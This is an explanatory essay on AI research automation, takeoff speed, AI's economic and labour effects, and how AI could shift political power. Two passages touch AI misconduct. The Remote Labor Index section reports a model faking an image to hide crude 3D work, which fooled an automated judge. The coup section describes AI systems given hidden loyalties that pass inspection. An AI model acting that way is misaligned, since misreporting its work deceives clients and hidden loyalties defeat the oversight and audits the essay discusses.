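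Until August 2026, the AI Futures Project's model left out this delay and assumed that software improvements could be used at once. The new version simulates the leading company's training run. This change made takeoff, the period between the automation of AI research and superintelligence, somewhat slower under both Kokotajlo's and Lifland's assumptions, and lowered the chance of a very fast one. The modellers warned that the model might still leave out similar delays.

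Two of them then adjusted the results by hand. Lifland shortened his takeoffs because the model leaves out AI's ability to speed up the design and production of chips. For the same reason, Brendan Halstead capped the time from an Automated Coder to Top-Expert-Dominating AI. Each simulation was equally likely to have a cap of two years, five years, ten years or no cap. But he also set a minimum of six months in a quarter of the simulations, in case real research has steps that must happen one after another. The model's estimate of takeoff length evidently depends a good deal on such judgements.

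Davidson and Houlden estimated a 60% chance that a software-driven takeoff would fit more than three years of AI progress into one year, and a 20% chance that it would fit more than ten. Three years of progress in one would be extraordinary, but still far slower than the pace in *AI 2027*.

### Judgement and unchecked answers

Faster coding helps less once researchers spend most of their time on something else. Kwa, who introduced METR's time horizons, discusses this in a response to Anthropic's post on recursive self-improvement, which reported figures from the company's own staff. If researchers spent half their time coding before the speedup, and every project needs code and other work in fixed proportions, even instant coding could at most double both their output and the amount of useful code they write. A company that reports a larger increase in code must therefore be substituting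 coding for other work, or writing code that is worth less.

The other work includes setting priorities and judging which results to pursue, which OpenAI's researchers still do. This takes research taste. If AI's taste lags behind its coding, companies will run far more experiments but make only somewhat more discoveries. AI with better taste than people could ease the limit on experiments by getting more from each hour of computing power.

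Reliable feedback matters because AI trains best on tasks with checkable answers. Epoch AI found no acceleration on WeirdML V2, a machine-learning benchmark on which models cannot use external tools. Companies had not recently focused their training on that kind of task, which may explain the lack of acceleration. But Epoch had only about a year of earlier data, so it could easily have missed a change. Much of AI research is unusually easy to check, since researchers can measure whether a new training method lowers the error rate. The hard part is often predicting whether a small improvement will carry over to a much larger model.

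### Evidence from inside the companies

AI companies now report that AI does a good share of their research work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) announced in September that the company had met its goal of building an automated "research intern", a system that carries out well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The company aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. It doubts that overall progress will grow as fast as its output of code and experiments, because research has many other possible bottlenecks.

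OpenAI's November figures make the intern look less capable. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports that agents completed 46% of research tasks lasting two to four hours without human help. They succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed 75% of complex coding tasks for inference, the running of finished models. Naam compares the 80% time horizons inside OpenAI and Google, meaning the length of task that agents complete 80% of the time, with a benchmark projection of 26.7 hours for September. His ratios imply horizons of only about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 at Google. An unreliable agent can still be useful if a person can check its work quickly, but research without people would need much more reliable agents.

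*Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (METR, 2026) directly tested how much AI helps researchers. METR randomly assigned participants either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5, and gave everyone eight hours of working time to make a script for fine-tuning AI models run faster. Participants with Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, which made them 1.8 times as fast. This was a pilot on one easily measured task, and it compared two AI models rather than AI with no AI. But it doesn't rely on researchers' impressions, which have been badly wrong before. In May, METR (2026) had criticised Anthropic for relying on a staff survey about AI use, citing its small sample, the framing of its questions and the difficulty of getting well-calibrated answers.

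The broadest evidence is METR's finding that Anthropic's models have improved about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. When METR included other developers' models, the figure fell to 1.4, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR said the gap may exist because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would exaggerate its acceleration, or because other companies tune their models more closely to benchmarks. METR also found that AI working on its own could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training, though researchers saw early signs that it might soon.

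Anthropic has a formal threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress", which requires overall progress at twice the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much, plausibly because of AI. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, thinks the company has already crossed this threshold, while Anthropic says it may do so imminently. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that models from mid-July had already crossed an earlier-warning threshold, but agreed that they posed a low risk of catastrophe.

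### How much faster the researchers must be

Cotra argues that a doubling of overall progress implies a much larger speed-up for researchers. By the growth rates in Genewein and colleagues' report, hardware and spending increase computing power 3.75-fold each year, and better algorithms triple what companies get from it, so effective compute grows 11.25-fold. Doubling that pace would mean 11.25², or about 127-fold, growth in a year. If computing power still grows 3.75-fold, algorithms have to supply a 34-fold gain instead of a threefold one, so software must progress 3.2 times as fast. Cotra's own estimate is 2.5 to 3 times as fast, which she widens to 2 to 3 because the size of the overall acceleration is uncertain.

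She then assumes that labour and experiments matter equally, so progress grows with the square root of labour and researchers must be 4 to 9 times as productive. Since faster research also uses up easy discoveries sooner, her guess for today is around 10. Anthropic staff informally report about 12. Her figure means that each researcher does ten days' work in a day, not that each has ten assistants.

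That figure depends on how much extra computing power went into research. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that METR is confident faster growth in *training* compute did not cause the acceleration. Tadepalli's objection is about the computing power used for experiments, which a company would have good reason to increase if its researchers became more productive. After allowing for this, he puts AI's direct share of the acceleration below half, compared with METR's guess of about 80%. Under his formula, a 2.5-fold acceleration in software requires labour to be 5.3 times as productive if research computing power stayed on trend, but only 3 times as productive if it was twice the trend level.

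Faster progress that depends on buying chips can continue only while the company can buy more of them, whereas feedback with *r* above 1 would not need more chips. The doubled pace at Anthropic can't show whether *r* is above or below 1, because a single increase in speed would be expected at first in either case. Cotra's title for the compounding case refers to superintelligence within a year on a naive extrapolation, which depends entirely on the assumption that progress compounds.

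METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year. That is some evidence for compounding, but Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks. He also notes that Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 this year. So at least one well-informed sceptic underestimated the first stage of the loop.

### Tom Reed's objection

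Even a very successful loop might produce AI that is superb at AI research and mediocre at much else. Reed (2026), in *The Goodhart Singularity*, argues that automated research will not quickly lead to superintelligence across all domains. The title refers to Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good measure once people aim at it. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. AI gets good at what it can practise.
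2. For most work, AI companies have descriptions of the task but no record of anyone doing it. Code is an exception, because the text *is* the work. Training on what people write about running a company resembles training a chess program on commentary instead of games.
3. AI in a data centre can't generate the missing practice, because it can't tell whether it is improving at a task it doesn't understand.
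4. Companies must therefore deploy AI throughout the economy to get the data, and this takes time and money.

Reed answers the most obvious objection, that future AI will learn from far fewer examples, by saying that this doesn't help when there are none. He also argues that AI can't simply simulate the work, because some of the information doesn't exist yet. For example, companies learn what customers want only when customers choose, so a data centre can't compute it in advance. He supports the worry about measurement with a finding that human maintainers would reject almost half of the solutions that automatic graders accept on SWE-bench, a test of software repair. AI's scores can therefore improve faster than its usefulness, even in coding.

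The best reply is that AI may not need the examples before it is deployed. People start unfamiliar jobs and learn as they go, and AI that learned equally well could pool the experience of thousands of copies. Reed doubts that automated researchers could develop such a learning method without a varied set of real problems to test it on, and points out that evolution had such a set. But software, mathematics, games and scientific data already provide a lot of variety. A method that learned quickly across all of these might well transfer to a new office job, though nobody has shown that it would.

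Reed's objection also weakens as adoption grows, since companies with over a billion users already see a lot of real work. It is much stronger against a sudden, secret takeoff than against a fast one alongside deployment. Even he thinks the world will almost certainly look abnormal in 50 years. And AI that is superhuman only at research or computer security could shift political power before it could manage a large company.

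### Other frictions

Genewein and colleagues are less definite. They describe four routes from AGI to superintelligence that can reinforce one another: more computing power, new algorithms, groups of cooperating agents, and recursive improvement. Each route faces frictions, and they consider the size of each friction an open research question.

| Friction | What might offset it |
|---|---|
| High-quality human text may run out later this decade | Models can learn from simulations and from acting in the world |
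| Training on AI-generated data can degrade today's models | More capable AI might produce better data |
| Steady gains in ability may need exponentially more computing power | Better algorithms raise effective compute without new chips |
| Some problems remain too hard for brute force | Good approximations often suffice |
| Copies of one model may lack the variety that helps human teams | Agents can specialise and share information very quickly |
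| Money, energy and materials must keep growing | The cost of running a fixed AI workload falls at least fourfold a year |

Their account of recursive improvement covers more than the equation for *r*. AI can improve its successors by writing better code, by producing proofs, tools and training data that save later work, and by dividing labour among agents. Having several mechanisms makes a single blockage less likely to stop the loop. It also makes *r* harder to estimate, because the records of past software research mostly cover improvements to code. The report doesn't assign probabilities to the outcomes, and says that growth could explode, taper off fairly quickly or do anything in between.

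### Observations that would settle it

The most direct test would be to time successive doublings of software efficiency at a company where AI does nearly all the research on a fixed stock of chips. The fifth doubling would take 0.57 times as long as the first if *r* were 1.25, and twice as long if *r* were 0.8, a gap large enough to show up even in rough data. Companies are unlikely to stop buying chips to run this test, but one could publish its research computing power, staff numbers and efficiency gains each quarter, and outsiders could then separate the contributions as Tadepalli tries to do. If progress kept accelerating while research computing power grew only at its old rate, that would be strong evidence that *r* is above 1.

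METR's method of randomly assigning models could test research judgement if the tasks were open-ended. Researchers would choose between experiments proposed by AI and by people without knowing who had proposed each one. They would then run both sets and count how many experiments in each set produced an improvement that held up in a full-sized model. If AI matched the best human researchers on that count, the main reason to keep people involved in the research would be gone.

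Reed's objection needs a separate test, on work that a model has had no chance to practise. He would be wrong about practice if each generation of AI that automated researchers build does better at unfamiliar jobs, as judged by customers or employers, without new data from those jobs. If the gains stay in coding and mathematics until a company collects data from each new field, he is right, and the speed of deployment would limit how capable AI becomes as well as how widely people use it.

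## How fast AI ability turns into economic change

How much AI adds to the economy depends on both the work it can do and the work it can't yet do. Economists who expect small gains and those who expect explosive growth mostly accept this, but they make different assumptions about how much work will be left for people.

### The bottleneck formula

Suppose AI makes a share *s* of some work *k* times faster and leaves the rest unchanged. Work that used to take one day now takes (1 − *s*) days for the unchanged part and *s*/*k* days for the faster part, so

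speed-up = 1 / ((1 − *s*) + *s*/*k*).

If half the work goes ten times faster, the overall speed-up is 1 / (0.5 + 0.05), or about 1.8. Computer engineers call this Amdahl's law and use it to calculate how much faster a program runs with extra processors.

| Share of the work AI speeds up | That share goes 2 times faster | 10 times faster | Instantly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.3 | 1.8 | 2 |
| 90% | 1.8 | 5.3 | 10 |
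| 99% | 2.0 | 9.2 | 100 |
| 100% | 2 | 10 | No limit |

Automating the last few tasks can raise output far more than automating the first ones. Automating the first 50% of the work can at most double output, while going from 90% to 99% raises the maximum from 10 times the original output to 100 times. An economy could therefore gain little from AI for years and then gain a lot from what looks like a small further improvement.

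The formula assumes that people need every kind of work in fixed proportions. That is roughly true of a hospital, which can't make up for missing nurses by producing more paperwork, but less true of an advertiser, who might replace one expensive film with hundreds of cheap ones. If buyers always spent half their money on each of two kinds of output, and AI made one kind ten times cheaper, combined output would rise by a factor of √10, or about 3.2, instead of the 1.8 the formula gives. But the economist William Baumol pointed out that spending often shifts toward the output that hasn't become cheaper. When manufactured goods became cheap, people spent a growing share of their income on services such as teaching and care, where productivity grew slowly, and this held back average productivity growth.

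Bottlenecks limit the size of the gain but not how quickly it arrives. Doubling output adds about 7% a year to growth if it takes ten years, and under 2% if it takes forty. Someone who believes that humans will always do half of all work could therefore still expect a very turbulent decade if the gain comes quickly.

### Growth when AI can do everything

In today's economy, investment runs into diminishing returns because machines need people to run them. A company that doubles its machines without hiring anyone gets much less than double the output. If AI and robots could do every task, new machines would also supply the labor, and this limit would disappear.

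Suppose a machine costing $100 produces $60 of output a year, owners reinvest half of that output, and 10% of the machines wear out each year. The stock of machines then grows by 30% − 10% = 20% a year and doubles every 3.8 years, even if nobody invents anything. If AI also does the research, each new machine produces more than the last, and the growth rate rises.

Philip Trammell and Anton Korinek reviewed theoretical models of this kind in 2023. According to Karger and colleagues' summary of the review, automating both production and research could make the growth rate itself grow exponentially (double-exponential growth) or make output reach infinity on a fixed date (hyperbolic growth). In a later model by Korinek, after AGI, productivity grows by more than 18% a year, but wages collapse unless governments redistribute income.

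In *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023), Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu estimate that if somebody develops AI that can broadly replace human labour, there is roughly a 50% chance of economic growth far above recent historical rates by 2100. The other 50% covers the chance that regulation, physical limits or failures to make AI do what its owners want will prevent such growth.

Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025) simulates AI development and the economy together. Investment buys computing power, which together with better algorithms determines how much work AI can automate. Automation raises output, and some of that output pays for more computing power. The model also includes adjustment costs, the extra expense of building quickly, which limit how fast investment can grow. Users can change the assumptions and see how growth changes. The results show what those assumptions imply but aren't independent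 evidence for them.

All of these models depend on AI that can do physical and care work as well as office work. If AI could do only knowledge work, which Nathan Lambert counts as half of the economy, the top row of the table would apply.

### Acemoglu's 0.07 points

In 2024 the economist Daron Acemoglu estimated that AI would add only about 0.07 percentage points a year to productivity growth over the next decade. He was measuring total factor productivity, the part of output growth that extra workers and equipment don't explain. Estimates like his rest on a simple multiplication:

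gain ≈ share of the economy's work that AI takes over × average cost saving on that work.

For example, if AI took over 5% of all work by value and cut its cost by 14%, productivity would rise by 0.05 × 0.14 = 0.7% in total, or 0.07% a year for ten years. Karger and colleagues explain that Acemoglu's figure is low because he judged that most of the tasks AI could affect were worth little, or that AI couldn't yet do them reliably, or both.

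Other economists have made more generous assumptions. Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel started from estimates of which tasks GPT-4 could do with supporting software. Their results depended on how many companies adopt AI and how many of those tasks are profitable to automate. Filippucci, Gal and Schief used each industry's exposure to AI and allowed for the effect Baumol described.

| Estimate | Added to annual productivity growth | Total after ten years |
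|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu | About 0.07 points | 0.7% |
| Filippucci, Gal and Schief | 0.25 to 0.6 points | 2.5% to 6% |
| Aghion and Bunel | 0.5 to 1.3 points | 5% to 14% |
| Korinek's economy after AGI | Total growth above 18% | More than fivefold |

The estimates in the first three rows differ in how much work they assume AI of roughly the 2024 generation would take over, and how much it would save. Korinek's row is about AI that can do everything. The multiplication has no term for AI that makes discoveries or builds more AI, and Aghion and Bunel themselves expect the gains to fade unless AI automates the production of ideas. Acemoglu and Korinek could both be right, because their estimates are about different technologies.

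Acemoglu's premise about reliability has become much less plausible, as the freelance projects described below show. His doubts about how much of the work is worth automating, and how soon employers will automate it, have held up better.

### Jobs and use at work

American employers cut 6,000 jobs in November 2026, when economists had expected them to add 90,000. The Labor Department also took 78,000 jobs off its earlier figures for September and October (PBS News, *U.S. hiring stalls as employers cut 6,000 jobs in November*, 2026). Yet unemployment fell to 4% (Scripps News, *US hiring unexpectedly stalls as employers cut 6,000 jobs in November*, 2026). CBS News' *U.S. labor market unexpectedly shed 6,000 jobs in November* (2026) connected the stall to high interest rates and inflation. We can learn almost nothing about AI from a single month, because the survey's margin of error on a monthly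 change is more than 100,000 jobs and dozens of other things affect the total.

Layoffs that companies attribute to AI are hardly better evidence. A company may blame AI for cuts it would have made anyway, because that sounds better to investors than weak sales. Layoff counts also miss companies that respond to AI by no longer hiring graduates rather than by cutting existing staff.

*Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) cites surveys in which close to half of American workers use AI at work. In Denmark, 41% of firms use it, the highest share in the European Union and double the EU average. Many workers also use AI for tasks outside their own occupation. *Work at the Frontier* (Chin and Richmond, 2026), a study for OpenAI, found that 43.5% of work messages to ChatGPT that concerned a specific occupation were about one other than the user's own.

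The best data on how much workers use chatbots come from a late-2024 survey of 25,000 Danish workers in 11 occupations, including accountants, teachers and software developers (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2026, *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*). Where the employer did nothing, about 40% of workers had used a chatbot at work and 7% used one daily. Where the employer encouraged use and provided both training and a company chatbot, 93% had used one and 28% did so daily.

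In the workplaces keenest on AI, 19% of workers reported saving more than an hour a day. An hour is about an eighth of a working day, so these savings alone come to at least 2.4% of all working time. That would be a respectable productivity gain for one technology in two years. But the figure relies on workers' own estimates of time saved, and such estimates were badly wrong in METR's trial with software developers. It also comes from the most committed employers. Most users (85%) said they spent the saved time on other tasks. If those tasks are worth less, output rises by less than 2.4%.

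Humlum and Vestergaard compare the result to the puzzle about computers and productivity that prompted Paul David's work on the dynamo. Firms that adopt a new technology first spend time and money on training, checking and reorganising. The benefits come later, so measured productivity can stagnate or dip before it rises, a pattern economists call the productivity J-curve. This is a plausible account of AI so far, but a technology that never raised productivity would look the same in its first few years.

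### The Remote Labor Index

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) tests whether AI can complete paid freelance projects from start to finish. Its 240 projects, most of them past work bought from freelancers on Upwork, include 3D animation, architecture, marketing and data analysis. Each comes with the client's brief, the input files and the work the professional delivered. The median project took the professional 11.5 hours and cost $200.

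AI agents get the same brief and files as the professional. Human evaluators compare the AI's work with the professional's and decide whether a reasonable client would accept it. The automation rate is the share of projects on which the AI's work is at least as good as the professional's.

In October 2025 the best agent completed 2.5% of the projects, or about six. By July 2026 Claude Fable 5 had reached 15.8%, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* reports 41.3%, or about 99 projects, for the company's November model. Three other recent models in Anthropic's comparison score between 17.9% and 21.3%, so only one model has made the latest jump so far. Because there are so few projects, each score after the first has a margin of error of around five or six points.

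Part of the rise before July came from giving AI a better setup to work in. The Center for AI Safety let each model work for up to 24 hours on a computer with more than 30 professional applications. A second agent acted as a demanding client and sent work back for revision. This makes it hard to tell how much the models themselves improved, but a paying customer could use the same setup.

An automation rate of 41.3% doesn't mean that AI can do 41.3% of remote jobs, because Mazeika and colleagues left out work that requires talking with other people and work whose results take time to judge, such as improving a website's search ranking. Employees are hard to replace partly because they do these kinds of work.

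The client also has to check whether the AI succeeded. Suppose checking takes a fifth of the time a person would need to do the project, and a person redoes every failure from scratch. Then using AI takes 0.2 + (1 − *p*) of the original human time, where *p* is the automation rate.

| Automation rate | Human time needed, compared with no AI |
|---|---|
| 2.5% | 118% |
| 15.8% | 104% |
| 41.3% | 79% |
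| 90% | 30% |

Under these assumptions, using AI would have taken people more time than it saved until some point between July and November 2026, even though its score had already risen sixfold. This may be one reason rapid progress on benchmarks has had so little visible effect on the economy. The threshold changes if checking is easier or people can repair a failed attempt, and it also depends on price. The Center for AI Safety allowed Fable 5 up to $150 per project, and half the projects had cost $200 or less, so it is not clear that AI was much cheaper.

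Checking is also hard to automate. The Center for AI Safety built an AI judge and tuned it on older models, but the judge gave GPT-5.5 a score of 17.9%, nearly three times the human evaluators' 6.25%. In one case, GPT-5.5 used an image generator to fake an attractive picture of a bathroom, when the 3D model it was supposed to show was crude and untextured. A judge would have needed to open the 3D file to notice.

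The index also casts doubt on time horizons outside software. METR's method assumes that AI does worse on tasks that take people longer, but on the freelance projects, success did not fall as projects got longer. Models finished some coding and digital art that would take a person hours, but failed at transcribing music, which a skilled person can do quickly. So a forecaster who projects METR's horizon forward to "one working year" can't assume AI will then be able to do every job made up of shorter tasks.

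Epoch AI has given models a stricter test, using tasks from its own staff's work, such as graphic design and planning research projects. In October, *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reported that the best models earned 65% of the available marks. In November, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found that none of six models met the standard Epoch expects of an employee. Fable 5.2 may have done better on the index because a freelance brief normally supplies context that models had to gather themselves in Epoch's tasks.

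The freelance market seems to be changing rather than collapsing. OpenAI's *Work at the Frontier*, written with Upwork in November, found that demand was shifting between kinds of work and that AI-related projects had larger budgets and involved more hours. Both companies benefit from that conclusion, and it shows little about what happens to freelancers whose kind of project is no longer in demand.

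### The dispute over young workers

If AI is already replacing workers, entry-level office jobs are a likely place to see it happening. Beginners do much of the routine work that AI learned from textbooks and manuals, while experienced staff rely more on knowledge nobody has written down.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues look for this effect in records from the payroll company ADP. They follow the same firms from January 2021 to June 2026, with 3.5 to 5 million employees each month, and sort occupations into five groups by how many of their tasks a language model could speed up. Between November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, and June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by about 11% in the two most exposed groups and grew by about 10% in the other three. Employment of young workers in the exposed groups was therefore about 19% lower than if it had grown as fast as in the other three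 (0.89 / 1.10 = 0.81). Older workers show no comparable gap.

Many articles still quote the 13% from the study's first version in August 2025. That number came from a regression that adjusted for shocks to individual firms, so it isn't comparable with the 19%. By the simpler measure used for the 19%, the shortfall was 15% in July 2025 and has grown by four percentage points since.

The gap comes from employers hiring fewer young people into exposed jobs, while those already in them have not been leaving or losing them at a higher rate. The decline is concentrated in occupations where people use Claude to do tasks for them. Young workers' employment has not followed the same pattern where people mostly use it to help them work. This difference is the study's best evidence that AI is responsible, because high interest rates or the end of remote work wouldn't obviously produce it. In *Canaries,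 Interest Rates, and Timing* (2026), the same economists argued that interest rates affect employment overall but are a poor explanation for the fall in entry-level hiring.

Education is a more serious problem for these findings. Before any adjustment, young people's employment in the most exposed fifth of occupations fell by 18 percentage points relative to the least exposed fifth. Adjusting for the share of graduates in each occupation reduces the relative fall to 9 points, and with all the controls together it is 8, which is not clearly different from zero. Employers may need fewer graduates for reasons unrelated to AI, or AI may be replacing what graduates learn, in which case the adjustment removes part of AI's effect. The data can't distinguish between these explanations. Exposed occupations had also started to diverge from others during the pandemic, before ChatGPT, and the gap is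 smaller in national surveys than in ADP's records. Brynjolfsson and colleagues call their findings descriptive and don't claim to have measured AI's causal effect.

Humlum and Vestergaard approached the question through the firms. They linked their survey to Danish government records of everyone's pay and hours, then compared workplaces that encouraged chatbots with workplaces that didn't:

effect = (change at adopters since ChatGPT) − (change at non-adopters since ChatGPT).

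This removes the effect of anything that hit both groups equally, such as interest rates. They found the same decline among young workers in exposed occupations as in the United States, but it was no larger at workplaces that had adopted chatbots. They could also rule out average effects of more than 2% on individual workers' earnings or hours, even among daily chatbot users.

The subtraction also removes any effect AI has on both groups. A firm that hasn't adopted chatbots may still stop hiring juniors because it expects to need fewer of them soon, or because its customers now do the work themselves with AI. The Danish data also end in December 2024, before companies had much use for agents that complete whole projects.

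By contrast, a second Danish study, *Prompting Change* (Bonin, Darougheh and Kuchler, 2026), found lower employment at firms that adopted AI. It used the same government employment records but a different survey, which asks roughly 4,000 firms whether they use AI. The study compared firms that first adopted AI in 2023 with firms of similar size in the same industry that never did. Over two years, employment at the adopters fell about 8% below its earlier trend, or about 14% with a different weighting, while wages stayed flat. As in the American study, the shortfall was concentrated among workers under 30 and came from less hiring.

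The two Danish results conflict, possibly because the studies use different methods. Bonin and colleagues measure each firm against its own trend before 2023, so a firm whose unusually fast growth returned to normal would seem to have lost workers. They also find the largest shortfall in jobs where AI should assist people, whereas Brynjolfsson and colleagues find it where AI replaces them. Humlum and Vestergaard count a workplace as an adopter if it encourages chatbot use, which may be weak evidence that it has changed how it works. AI has probably reduced the hiring of young people somewhat, but nobody has a reliable estimate of how much.

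Even the full American gap amounts to little more than 1% of all jobs. The most exposed occupations employed 57% of the 22- to 25-year-olds in ADP's records, so a gap of 21 percentage points is about 12% of that age group's jobs, and the age group makes up less than a tenth of the workforce in the data. Some of the young people affected found other work. Brynjolfsson and colleagues see no economy-wide displacement, and neither do Bonin and colleagues in Denmark.

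### What would separate the two views by 2028

These data fit both main forecasts. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to become more capable while the economy changes slowly, as has happened. The AI Futures Project expects the large changes to come after AI research is automated. Companies have not finished automating it, so that forecast gave no reason to expect much change in the 2026 employment figures either. The data count against the view that AI can't do real paid work and the view that mass unemployment would have arrived by now.

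In 2025, Dario Amodei predicted that AI could eliminate half of all entry-level white-collar jobs and push unemployment to between 10% and 20% within one to five years. We can test this forecast against statistics. If unemployment rose in a straight line from today's 4% to 10% by the spring of 2030, it would be about 7.5% at the end of 2028.

Both sides expect further gains on the Remote Labor Index, so those gains won't help much in deciding between the two views. Measures of what employers do are more useful. The thresholds below are rough.

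| Reading at the end of 2028 | If transformation takes decades | If it takes years |
|---|---|---|
| Shortfall of young American workers in exposed jobs | About 30% at the recent pace, or less | Well above 30%, with a similar gap among workers over 30 |
| How employers reduce staff | Less hiring | Layoffs of experienced people too |
| Growth in American output per hour | Up to about 3% a year, as in the late-1990s computer boom | Above 4% for two years running |
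| Danish firms that use AI | Fewer staff than trend, but people find work elsewhere | Fewer staff, and total employment falls |

Employment figures for young workers will probably change first. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Canaries dashboard* uses ADP payroll data to track employment by age and exposure, while the Danish studies depend on linked surveys that took economists more than a year to analyse. Productivity figures are published every quarter but fluctuate, and a recession can distort them because companies often lay off their least productive workers first.

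Productivity growth above 4% by the end of 2028 would be stronger evidence for the "years" view than its absence would be against it. Suppose the chance of such growth is 40% under the "years" view, since even an automated AI researcher built in 2027 might not affect the economy so soon, and 2% under the "decades" view. Someone who starts out evenly divided between the two should move to 95% for "years" if growth exceeds 4%, but only down to 38% if it doesn't.

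## How AI could change who holds political power

AI could alter politics before it shows up in economic statistics, because power can change hands when a few people act differently, such as a defence minister, the head of an intelligence agency or the managers of one AI company, while growth and employment figures change only when millions of firms and workers do. This could happen even if Narayanan and Kapoor are right that most organisations take decades to adapt. But the economic effects could also come first, since governments are often slow to adopt technology, and citizens would lose their bargaining power as workers only after AI had taken over much of the economy's work.

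Most writers on the subject specify the AI ability each mechanism needs rather than a year, so the timings in the table are based on earlier sections' forecasts of when AI will have those abilities.

| Mechanism | What AI must be able to do | Who has to adopt it | Earliest timing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persuading voters | Hold a convincing conversation | One company or campaign | Now |
| Watching a population | Read and sort messages, video and records | One government | Now |
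| Overtaking rival states | Find software flaws, speed up weapons research | A few laboratories and ministries | Partly now, more once AI does AI research |
| Replacing soldiers and officials | Outperform top experts in military and government work | One government or AI developer | 2027–28 on the fastest forecasts, plus time to deploy |
| Ending the state's need for its citizens | Do most paid work | Most of the economy | The 2040s on Scott Alexander's medians |

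### Rulers who need fewer people

Anyone who wants to seize power illegally needs soldiers who obey and officials who keep working. In August 1991, Soviet special forces declined to storm the Russian parliament building, and the coup against Mikhail Gorbachev collapsed within three days. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue in *AI-Enabled Coups*, a 2025 report for Forethought, that advanced AI could remove this check. They describe three routes:

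- A political or military leader replaces people with AI systems loyal to that leader alone, so nobody is left to refuse an illegal order.
- The leaders of an AI project give its systems a hidden loyalty to themselves, and the systems pass inspection before a government puts them to use.
- A few people in a company or government keep superhuman ability in strategy, weapons design or hacking to themselves, and build up power until they can take over.

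All three require AI that outperforms top human experts in the relevant fields. The nearest milestone is Top-Expert-Dominating AI, which the AI Futures Project thinks could exist before 2028. Exclusive access could become dangerous soonest, because it involves only people already inside one organisation. Replacing an army would take much longer, since it needs robots, factories and budgets that legislatures have to approve.

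Nobody has attempted such a coup, so the argument that one could happen rests on the history of ordinary coups and on reasoning about incentives. Davidson and his co-authors worry that leaders will overcome military resistance to AI systems that answer to one person by introducing them step by step, each time citing efficiency or a foreign rival. But whom an AI system obeys is a design decision, and a force of machines that reliably refused illegal orders would make a coup harder than it is today. Davidson's team therefore recommends rules on lawful use, audits for hidden loyalties and buying critical systems from several independent suppliers.

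### Citizens who lose their leverage

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, describe a slower loss of power that needs no plotters. In their account, voting is only one reason why governments take citizens' interests into account. The other is that governments need people, and AI would weaken that need in three places:

1. **Taxes.** Governments live largely off their citizens' work, so they have reason to educate people and keep them productive. If AI produced most of the income, they would depend on the owners of AI instead.
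2. **Force.** Police and soldiers come from the population and can refuse orders. Automated forces would remove that restraint and make protest easier to stop.
3. **Law.** Officials and judges apply rules with human discretion. If AI drafted and interpreted the law, it could become too complex for people to use or challenge.

The closest historical parallel is the rentier state, which lives off oil or similar income instead of taxing its people. Such governments can buy the loyalty of elites and the army, and they tend to listen less to everyone else. The parallel supports the argument only partly, because Norway was a stable democracy before it found oil and has remained one. Outside income seems to do more harm where institutions are already weak. Kulveit and colleagues could answer that Norway still needs its citizens as soldiers and civil servants, while a fully automated state would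 not.

Pensioners are a harder case for the theory. They neither work nor fight, yet they do very well in most democracies because they vote. However, they depend on younger people to run and enforce the system that counts those votes, so their example doesn't show that votes alone would be enough.

A simple economic theory of politics has also failed before. Forty years ago, many people expected privatisation and open markets to make citizens less dependent on the state and so push dictatorships towards democracy. A writer with a book on the subject told Fortune (2026) that dictatorships are as repressive as ever. That theory concerned citizens' dependence on the state, while Kulveit and colleagues are concerned with the state's dependence on citizens, but its failure is a reason to distrust any direct inference from who earns the money to who holds power.

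How soon governments could need workers less depends almost entirely on which economic forecast is right. The economists surveyed by Karger and colleagues expect workers to receive nearly half of output in 2050 even if AI progress is rapid, so a government would still need them. If the AI Futures Project is right about automated research, that need could fade in the 2030s.

*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticizes these scenarios for assuming that AI progress continues uninterrupted while people lose influence. People who noticed they were losing power would have strong reasons to interrupt it. Kulveit and colleagues expect this to be difficult, because companies that profit from AI would spend some of that money on shaping policy and opinion. The early stages might also look like good government, with less crime, less petty corruption and better public services. They admit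 that nobody has a concrete and plausible plan for preventing the outcome.

### Surveillance

Secret police used to need many people to listen. East Germany's Stasi had about 90,000 staff and well over 150,000 informants for a population of 16 million. Language models can do much of the reading. If a government captured 10,000 words a day from each of 50 million adults, and a small model could read a million words for 15 cents, reading everything would cost $75,000 a day, or about $27 million a year. The government would still have to collect the data and act on what it found, but labour would no longer limit how many people it could watch.

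Evidence that AI affects political power predates chatbots. Martin Beraja and colleagues found in *AI-tocracy* (2023) that local governments in China bought more facial-recognition technology after unrest, and that these purchases reduced later unrest. This evidence is stronger than anything researchers have found in elections. But China was already authoritarian, so the finding doesn't show that surveillance would make a democracy authoritarian.

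### Persuasion in experiments

In the largest study of AI persuasion, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), 76,977 British adults each talked with one of 19 models about one of 707 political issues. Before and after the conversation, which lasted nine minutes on average, they rated their agreement with a statement on a scale from 0 to 100. The four leading models in the final experiment moved opinion by 8.6 to 11.8 points compared with a control group. A conversation with GPT-4o was 41% more persuasive than a 200-word message it had written.

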